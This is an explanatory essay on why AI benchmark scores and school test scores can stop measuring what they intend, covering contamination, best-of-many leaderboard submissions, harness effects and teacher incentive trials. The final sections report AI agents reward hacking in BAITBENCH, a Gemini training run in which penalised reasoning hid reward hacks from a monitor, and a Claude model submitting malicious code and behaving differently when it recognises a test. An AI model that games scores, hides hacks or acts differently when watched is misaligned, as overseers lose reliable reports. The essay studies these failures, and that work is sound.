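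The most likely explanation is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues recorded how often workers picked each image when asked for examples of its class, and built three test sets from the same pool. Where workers had picked the images 73% of the time on average, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, so a detail of how researchers choose images can change scores by 14 points. How often workers picked the images can't be the whole explanation, because they picked the original images only 71% of the time, and by that measure the first new set should have been no harder. Recht and colleagues also accept that tuning on the old images could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

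Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The new set, called GSM1k, was written without help from AI, and they checked the match in several ways. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.

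This time the drops were uneven. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse to some degree. The most capable models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

An uneven drop is stronger evidence against the old scores than a uniform one. Suppose two models each solve 80% of the old items. If the new items are half a logit harder for everyone, both models fall to 71%. If instead one falls to 78% and the other to 65%, a general rise in difficulty can't explain the gap, because it would have lowered both scores equally. The comparison works only for models with similar old scores, since the same half logit lowers a score of 95% by just 3 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared models that were at a similar level on GSM8K.

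Neither pattern is conclusive. The drop will also be uniform if all developers have tuned their models equally to the old items. An uneven drop can occur without any tuning if the new items contain more of something that one family of models does badly on.

Memorised problems explain only part of the drop on GSM1k. A model that assigns a high probability to the text of GSM8K may have been trained on it. Models that assigned higher probabilities did tend to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models hardly dropped at all, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model did best on it. The drops were small compared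 with the scores. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

### Rewording old items

Writing a thousand new problems is expensive, so some researchers reword old ones. A model that has learned the subject should still answer correctly, but one that has memorised the original question may not.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and on versions rewritten by GPT-4o. When the rewrites described people and things indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy fell 7.0 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.6.

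These results are weak evidence of memorisation. An indirect description makes a question harder, because the reader first has to work out what it refers to. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only model that did not do worse on them, so the wording may have suited it. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the researchers probably made a mistake in collecting its answers. The reported averages also seem inconsistent, with a drop of 7.0 points across models but 11.5 points across subjects, although each subject had about the same number of questions.

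The same paper shows how much estimates of contamination depend on the method. A web search flagged 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions as available online with their answers. A second method, which asked models to restore a hidden word or wrong answer option, flagged an average of 72.5%. But language models are good at predicting missing words in any text, so their success rate should be compared with their rate on newly written questions, which is far above the near-zero rate of random guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar's estimate that contamination adds 4 points to accuracy comes from a fixed formula (accuracy × share of contaminated questions × 0.4) rather than from the models' results on contaminated and clean questions.

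In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on deliberately degraded questions. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passed each question as fully as it could to another copy, which had to answer it. In the noisy conditions, one or more copies deleted parts of the question, rewrote the rest and added irrelevant details before passing it on. Many models did better in some noisy conditions than in the clean one, which Song and colleagues interpret as fragments of the question triggering a memory of it. However, several copies do more work on the question than one does, so a fairer control would have the same number of copies pass on the full question.

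### Dated and hidden items

Some benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench with its programming-contest problems, add new items over time and record their dates. Researchers can then compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training data ends. If the model does worse on the later problems, it may have memorised the earlier ones, or the later contests may have been harder. Testing a second model with more recent training data helps to tell these explanations apart, as in this hypothetical case.

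| Training data ends | Problems from 2024 | Problems from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 70% | 55% |
| December 2025 | 74% | 71% |

If the 2025 problems were just harder, both models should lose roughly 15 points. The second model lost only 3, so about 12 points of its score on the 2025 problems may come from having seen them. But the model may also be better at hard problems, as Meng and colleagues found for newer models on this benchmark.

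Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, combine LiveCodeBench's dated versions, assuming they are equally difficult. This is convenient for rating benchmarks, but it discards the information needed for a comparison by date.

Newly generated questions raise the same problem. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4, now an old model, correctly answered 65% of published physics questions but only 26% of generated ones. Fodor sees the gap as a sign of extensive contamination, but the generated questions may also have required more calculation.

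Benchmark developers can also keep the test items secret. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of unfamiliar visual puzzles and, in the latest version, interactive environments. It reports top scores only on its semi-private and private sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Secrecy is harder to guarantee when a company runs its model on its own servers, because researchers have to send it the questions. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with GSM1k and held back some questions in case of a leak.

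*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. If the set stayed private, memorised answers can't explain the rise. But entrants could practise on public puzzles of the same kind, so the result shows that their systems can solve new ARC puzzles, not how well they would do on other reasoning tasks.

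### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released this set in August 2024 after software engineers removed flawed problems from a larger one. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

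OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty problems as the first of two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a particular function name that the problem description never mentions, and others check for features that the description doesn't specify.

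The second reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, the models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier.

Each fault makes the other worse. A model that has seen the original fix can supply the function name that the tests require, while a model that hasn't may write a working solution and still fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out, along with the software version that introduced it.

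Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark. In the previous six months, the best score had risen 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Exposure could therefore have affected scores by as much as six months of apparent progress, although earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

The faulty problems also matter more as models improve. OpenAI's audit found about 82 of them, which leaves about 418 that are presumably sound. When the best models could solve only half of the benchmark, most differences between them could come from the sound problems. A model that has solved nearly all of the sound problems can improve much further only on the faulty ones, where having seen the fix helps. The difference between two top scores can therefore depend more on whether the models have seen the fixes, even if contamination hasn't increased.

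The published evidence doesn't show how much each model gained from exposure. OpenAI gives examples of recalled fixes but doesn't report the share of problems for which each model could recall one, and a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. Running the same models on new issues from the same projects would help measure that gain, if the new issues were equally difficult. OpenAI recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its method found fewer and milder cases of recall and no model reproduced a complete fix.

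### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can also raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best. In 2025 this practice led to a dispute over LM Arena (then still widely known as Chatbot Arena), a site where people vote between two AI models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish the score of just one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

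Suppose a company submits n equally good versions with a true score of 1,200, and chance variation in the votes gives each measured score a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured score will on average be

1,200 + 10 × dₙ

where dₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With 27 versions, the company can expect to publish a score of about 1,220 for a model that is no better than the rest.

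Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals. They do, and a 17-point difference is not surprising when each interval extends about 20 points either way. But a company that publishes the higher of two such scores still benefits from the noise.

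Versions usually differ in quality as well. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the best of 27 should score about 1,245. Since differences in quality account for 80% of the variance (400 out of 500), about 36 of the 45 extra points come from a better version and 9 from luck. As new votes come in, the score should settle at around 1,236.

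*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the operator's reply, criticises the researchers' simulation for mixing these two effects. The simulation is also hard to rely on because their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The operator's analysis found a gain of only about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes. For identical versions, this implies a standard error of about 5 points, because d₅₀ is 2.25. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the two sides' different assumptions about how much scores vary.

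LMArena also replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the luck, but Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argued that LMArena's first response had skipped the main problem, which is that readers lose useful information about how good a company's models usually are if the company can quietly withdraw poor results.

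New votes also can't show what the other 36 points represent. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers optimise for people's preferences. That's true if the score is supposed to measure which answers visitors prefer, but many people treat it as a measure of general capability. If voters like longer or more flattering answers, a company that selects the highest-scoring of 27 versions may end up with the most flattering one, and new voters with the same tastes will confirm its score. A test of factual accuracy, for example, could show whether that version is better in other ways.

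### One model with two scores

A model's score also depends on the software around it, often called a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. The harness has had a very large effect on scores on ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI systems in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal.

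In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap between set-ups for an earlier model.

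| | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted set-up preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapted run also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, perhaps because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

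The standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal interface. But the score also depends on how well a model takes notes. A model trained to use its earlier reasoning will do worse when the software discards that reasoning. The adapted figure measures the model and OpenAI's software together, which is closer to what a customer with access to both would get. Comparing that figure with another company's score on the standard set-up would be misleading.

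The adapted set-up helps the model remember what it has worked out, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies any answers, so the gap between the two scores is not a measure of inflation. Whether that help should count depends on what the score is meant to measure. The standard figure suits someone who wants to know what the model can do with only its own notes, and the adapted figure suits someone who plans to use the model with OpenAI's software.

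Mixing scores from the standard and adapted set-ups would badly distort the trend. A chart that used the standard score for GPT-6 Astra and the adapted score for GPT-6.2 Astra would show a gain of 37.3 points in about two months. When both models are compared on the same set-up, the gain was 7.6 points on the standard one and 0.1 on the adapted one, where there was almost no room to improve. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%.

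### Saturation and drift

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They compared the top score s₁ with the fifth-best score s₅ by calculating

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

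The result is close to 1 when the five best models' scores differ by less than chance variation could explain, and close to 0 when the scores are clearly apart. Values of 0.7 or more count as high.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 items and the top and fifth-best scores are 92% and 90%. Treating it as if it had 50 items gives a high saturation of 0.88, while using all 2,500 gives a very low 0.002. When they used the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than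 about how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models have similar scores that are still far below the maximum. Their index can't separate the two, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all score about 40% on a hard test would get a high index value, even though a better model might later score higher.

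High saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that hidden test items prevent saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden items, so even a large effect would have been hard to detect. Hidden items are meant to ensure that high scores don't come from memorised answers, so they should not prevent saturation if models really learn to do the task.

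The leaderboard is enough to show saturation, but detecting drift requires a second measure, such as fresh items of the same kind and difficulty. If the top models do equally well on the fresh items, they have probably mastered that kind of task. The leading models of 2024 were close to mastering GSM8K's kind of problem, as the best scored over 95% and frontier models showed little drop on new problems. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, top scores were approaching the share of problems that were sound, and OpenAI had evidence that exposure to the benchmark was helping models solve the faulty ones.

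An index of benchmark quality can fail to detect changes in what a benchmark's scores measure. Zhu and colleagues rated 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how many capable models report results on them. Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, came first, and GSM8K came 140th. None of these three criteria shows what a score measures. If some developers trained on a benchmark's answers and others did not, their scores would move further apart and the benchmark could get a better rating for separating models.

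### Whether gains carry over to practical work

Fresh items show whether a gain extends to more questions of the same kind, but users mostly want to know whether it extends to their work. In early 2025, Fodor complained that few benchmark developers had tested this. Fodor cites interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about AI models. Most of them doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks, but the interviews covered older benchmarks and recorded opinions, not results at work.

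Mathematics is now a clear case of ability carrying over from a benchmark to other work. Fodor questioned whether FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, would require the same insight from AI models as from people. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Open problems are an unusually good second measure, because they have no published solutions to memorise and mathematicians want the answers for their own sake. But a list of solved problems doesn't show how many the model failed to solve, or how much useful mathematics a 10-point gain on FrontierMath represents.

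It is harder to judge whether gains carry over to office work. GDPval tries to measure this by having professionals privately write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. These tasks are closer to a job than a multiple-choice test is, but a model that completes well-defined tasks may not succeed in a job where the worker first has to find out what the client needs. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. A company that chooses which benchmarks to report can make its model look better, just as it can by publishing only the best of 27 versions, although a missing result is not evidence of a poor one.

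TecStudio reports that users found faults in GPT-6.2 Astra despite its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Users who run into problems are more likely to post than users who don't, so complaints can't show how often the model fails. Researchers could run a better test by giving two successive models the same sample of workplace tasks and the same software, then having reviewers grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Repeating this with several pairs of models would show whether those with larger benchmark gains also improve more at the work.

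## Experiments that change incentives or preparation

Comparisons between state and national tests leave the cause of the gap uncertain. Texas pupils gained more on the state test than on the national one in the 1990s, but other things may have changed in those years, and we can't observe what would have happened without the high stakes. In an experiment, researchers choose at random which schools get an incentive. The schools with and without it then differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the incentive.

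Random assignment doesn't show what kind of change an incentive caused. Pupils may score higher because of better teaching or better exam technique, so researchers also need a second measure, and they have to consider how much of a real gain in learning it would detect.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya that the education ministry considered in need of help. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch aid organisation offered prizes to teachers in 50 of them, chosen at random. It scored each school by its pupils' average on the district's government exams. Teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the best and most improved schools won goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21–43% of a month's salary. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the organisation counted a missed exam as 15 out of 100 in most subjects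 and as 0 in English.

The organisation also gave pupils its own exams, which did not count towards the prizes. The table shows how far ahead the prize schools were in the second year, in standard deviations.

| | Effect of the prizes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Government exams, which counted | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| The organisation's exams, which did not count | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.11 |

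Narrow exam preparation would produce this pattern, but the difference between the effects on the two sets of exams is not statistically significant. The claim that preparation was narrow therefore depends on the other evidence Glewwe and colleagues collected.

About two thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from higher exam attendance. The prizes led seven more pupils in every hundred to sit the exams. Dropout didn't change, so the extra pupils would have been enrolled anyway. The formula counted an absent pupil as scoring about 13 on average across the seven subjects, while the average exam score was 38. Raising the score of seven pupils in a hundred from 13 to 38 lifts a school's average by about 1.8 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. The formula had partly come to measure how many pupils turned up, much as the pass rate at Paz's university came to depend on how many students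 handed in work.

The format of the exams also seems to have mattered. In the first year the organisation's exams were multiple-choice, like nearly all the government ones, and the prizes had the same small effect on both (about 0.05, which could be chance). The effects differed in the second year, when most of the organisation's questions required pupils to write an answer. However, teachers also took the prizes more seriously that year, after seeing colleagues win them.

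The second-year English exam allows a closer comparison because its harder part mixed 4 multiple-choice questions with 70 written ones. The prizes raised the chance of a correct answer by 3.6 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 2.2 on the written ones. Four questions are very few, but the difference is consistent with how pupils are coached. Teachers who run exam preparation classes in Kenya tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, which would not help them on written questions.

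Headmasters in the prize schools reported more of these classes. Surprise visits showed no improvement in teacher attendance, although about one teacher in five was absent on a typical day. Three quarters of the teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils at other schools.

A year after the prizes ended, the effect on scores calculated with the formula had disappeared. The estimated effect on government exam scores had fallen to 0.08, an estimate too imprecise to rule out that pupils had kept all of the earlier gain or none of it.

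### Bonuses for teachers in India

A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had more encouraging results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) compared 300 rural government schools. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on the school's average improvement in mathematics and language. In another 100, it depended on the improvement of the teacher's own pupils, and the remaining 100 had no bonuses. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement, above a threshold of five points in the first year. Teachers' usual salary was about 8,000 rupees a month.

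After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. Muralidharan and Sundararaman then looked for signs of drilling. Pupils in the bonus schools did 4.3 percentage points better on questions that had appeared in earlier tests, which teachers could have rehearsed, and 3.9 points better on new ones. They did 4.2 points better on multiple-choice questions and 3.7 points better on the rest. About 30% of the questions were conceptual, testing familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar way, and the gains on these were similar to those on textbook-style questions.

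All these questions came from the tests that determined the bonuses. Teachers who expected unfamiliar questions had a reason to prepare pupils for them, so the conceptual questions were also a target of the incentive. The gains on those questions still suggest that pupils had learned more than a set of memorised answers.

Scores in science and social studies are the second measure, because they didn't affect teachers' pay. Pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies. These gains were about as large as expected from the same pupils' progress in mathematics and language. Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that better reading and arithmetic helped pupils in other subjects. The same pattern could also arise if teachers worked harder in every subject. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that pupils may have learned exam technique in preparation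 classes and used it in the other tests too.

The gains kept growing after two years. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonuses finished 0.54 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.35 in language. A few exam tricks would probably not produce gains that grow for so long, though both subjects counted towards the bonuses.

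### Why the two trials differ

Neither country's programme improved teacher attendance, and both led to more exam preparation. Muralidharan and Sundararaman use a model to show how the same response could have opposite effects on learning.

Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 2 units to pupils' knowledge and 1 point to their exam score, while an hour of drilling adds 3 points to the score. Without a bonus, a teacher does two hours of good teaching a day, which adds 4 units of knowledge and 2 points. With a bonus tied to the score, the teacher drills for four hours instead, which adds 12 points. Pupils then learn less than before if an hour of drilling adds only 0.2 units of knowledge (0.8 in total), but more if it adds 1.5 (6 in total).

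How much pupils learn from drilling depends partly on the exam. Kenya's government exams were mostly multiple-choice and followed a familiar pattern. In the Indian trial, a testing firm wrote the tests, which included conceptual questions and were mostly not multiple-choice. Preparing pupils for such tests probably requires more teaching of the subject.

The Kenyan and Indian programs also treated absent pupils differently. In Kenya, getting an absent pupil to sit the exam could add 25 points to that pupil's result. Families had to pay about $2 for the exams, so teachers had many absent pupils to persuade. In India, outside teams tested pupils at their schools, and the formula treated an absent pupil as having made no progress or, in the second year, as having fallen back by five points. Indian teachers therefore had much less to gain from improving attendance at the tests.

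The Indian bonuses averaged about 36% of a month's salary, compared with roughly 15% in Kenya, where winners got prizes of similar value but only 24 of the 50 schools won. Indian teachers also earned more for each further point of improvement, whereas a Kenyan school that just missed a prize got nothing.

Only the Indian trial randomized part of the incentive design, namely whether bonuses were individual or school-wide. After two years, individual bonuses had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and school-wide bonuses by 0.15, which is close to the 0.14 that Kenya's school-wide prizes added to government exam scores. Paying teachers individually may therefore account for much of the difference in size between the Indian and Kenyan gains, but it doesn't explain why only the Indian gains extended to tests that didn't count toward the rewards.

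That contrast may be smaller than it looks. The Kenyan data are consistent with an effect of up to 0.11 on the exams that didn't count, and the interval for the Indian gain in science runs from 0.03 to 0.20. The second measures also differed, because the Kenyan one covered the rewarded subjects in a new format while the Indian one covered other subjects. The design of the exams and the formula seems most likely to explain the different results, but a trial would have to vary these features within one country to confirm it.

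### Training AI models on the test task

AI developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without training it on any of the benchmark's questions. They can add practice questions of the same kind to the training data, or try several data mixtures and keep the one that scores best on the benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. The researchers regard it, unlike contamination, as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

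They studied 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. They then fitted

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, r is the accuracy from guessing and cₑ is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

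The researchers then gave every model the same preparation, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, including some that had started at the level of guessing, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks.

This result alone doesn't prove that preparation caused the lead, since developers rarely publish their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to recreate the lead by preparing one of two copies of each older model. The prepared copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared when both copies got further preparation.

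They also changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (a set of school-level questions) and HellaSwag normally don't show the model a list of options. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. In this format, newer models scored within about a point of older ones. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, which lists the options for the model to choose from, the newer models led by more than 11 points.

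| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal preparation, in points | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Prepared and unprepared copies of older models | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Prepared and unprepared copies of older models | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, with listed options | ARC Challenge | 12.0 | 1.4 |
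| Newer and older models, with listed options | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Conversely, when the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1. A model that had memorised MMLU's answers should have kept much of its advantage without the options, so contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for the lead. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

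Small models had particular trouble with the format. Before preparation, a model needed about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations in training to do better than guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, the older models needed about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or one twenty-third as many. When scores improved suddenly as models grew, some researchers had taken this as a sign of new abilities. On MMLU, many of the smaller models apparently knew some of the answers but couldn't show it in that format.

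### What equal preparation removes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same preparation before comparing them. They point to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Hermes and colleagues gave similar advice about applicants for pilot training. Frankel and Kartik's model also supports the recommendation in this case.

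The adjustment changed the ranking of model families. As released, the Qwen 1.5 models did better than Llama 2 at the same computing power, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal preparation, all three families improved with computing power in much the same way. The adjusted scores would be a better guide for a company that plans to train a base model further.

Someone who wants to use a model as it is has a reason to prefer the original scores, because they distinguish a model that can already work through an arithmetic problem from one that would need 600,000 practice problems first. The adjustment removes this distinction, much as a six-month revision course before an exam would hide the difference between a pupil who had learned algebra at school and one who had not.

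The case for adjustment is therefore stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. MMLU is meant to test knowledge rather than skill at answering multiple-choice questions, while GSM8K is meant to test mathematical reasoning, which the practice problems also teach. The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K may have come from similar practice, but people also get better at mathematics by practicing. The experiment shows that preparation can produce such a lead, but not how far the skill extends beyond school arithmetic. To find that out, researchers would need to test the prepared models on other kinds of mathematics.

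Developers can still have made progress when models trained with equal computing power get equal scores. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after training with a similar amount of computing power, and it is much cheaper to run because it has 8 billion parameters rather than 70 billion.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and for five further benchmarks. All of this evidence concerns models from around 2022 to 2024. Developers now put much more effort into training after the base model is complete, and a short course of identical practice may not remove the differences in preparation. Outsiders can apply the method only to models they can train further.

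### Penalising a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can use this reasoning as an indicator of the model's behaviour, checking it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that put pressure on this indicator because a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

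Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

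These percentages measure different things. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and the number rose by the same 26%, to 126. The hacks it mentioned would have fallen by only 10%, from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement while the behaviour became more common and harder to spot.

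Google also did a similar run for comparison, in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change, rather than additional training. But the run was small and was not part of a production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

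### Shortcuts that raise a score

While Google's result concerns a model in training, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models working as agents on small data-analysis projects. Each agent had to build a prediction program and improve its score on a public test set. The researchers had planted a flaw in the data that let an agent raise this score with a method that would fail on new data. The second measure was the finished program's score on a hidden test set without the flaw.

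Seven agents each attempted 180 projects. Two AI judges examined the records and classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, which lowered its rate. In the runs where it did record experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

In two of the three kinds of project, an honest program could make useful predictions, and agents took the shortcut about three quarters of the time. In the third, the answers were random, so no honest program could expect to beat 50%, and agents took the shortcut only 16.3% of the time. The judges disagreed most about this third kind, but leaving it out would raise the overall rate to 77.5%.

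On projects scored by accuracy, the hacked programs typically did 25 percentage points worse on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with half a point for the others. This gap shows how much the public scores overstated the hacked programs' performance, but it doesn't independently confirm the judges' decisions, because the judges could see the hidden scores.

Half of the runs asked the agent only to get the best public score, so an agent that used the flaw was arguably following its instructions. The other half included a rule against relying on such flaws, and the hacking rate was 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the rule. The results varied widely between agents. The rule cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

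In the runs that both judges classified as hacking, six of the seven agents usually showed awareness of the problem, for example by naming the shortcut or questioning the method. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain most of these results. Google's experience suggests that if a developer penalised such remarks to improve behaviour, the remarks might disappear while the hacking continued.

The agents in this study are no longer the newest. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be a real improvement if the models also cheat less outside tests.

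### When a model recognises a test

An October 2026 result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows why this is hard to establish. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* examined an earlier test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the Institute replayed the situation, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

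The newer models may have become less willing to attack anyone, or they may behave better only when they think someone is testing them. Both explanations could produce the same test result.

| | Old model | New model, if only recognition has changed | New model, if behaviour has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test runs it recognises as tests | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Attack rate when it recognises a test | 10% | 10% | 18% |
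| Attack rate when it does not | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Attack rate in the test as a whole | 42% | 18% | 18% |

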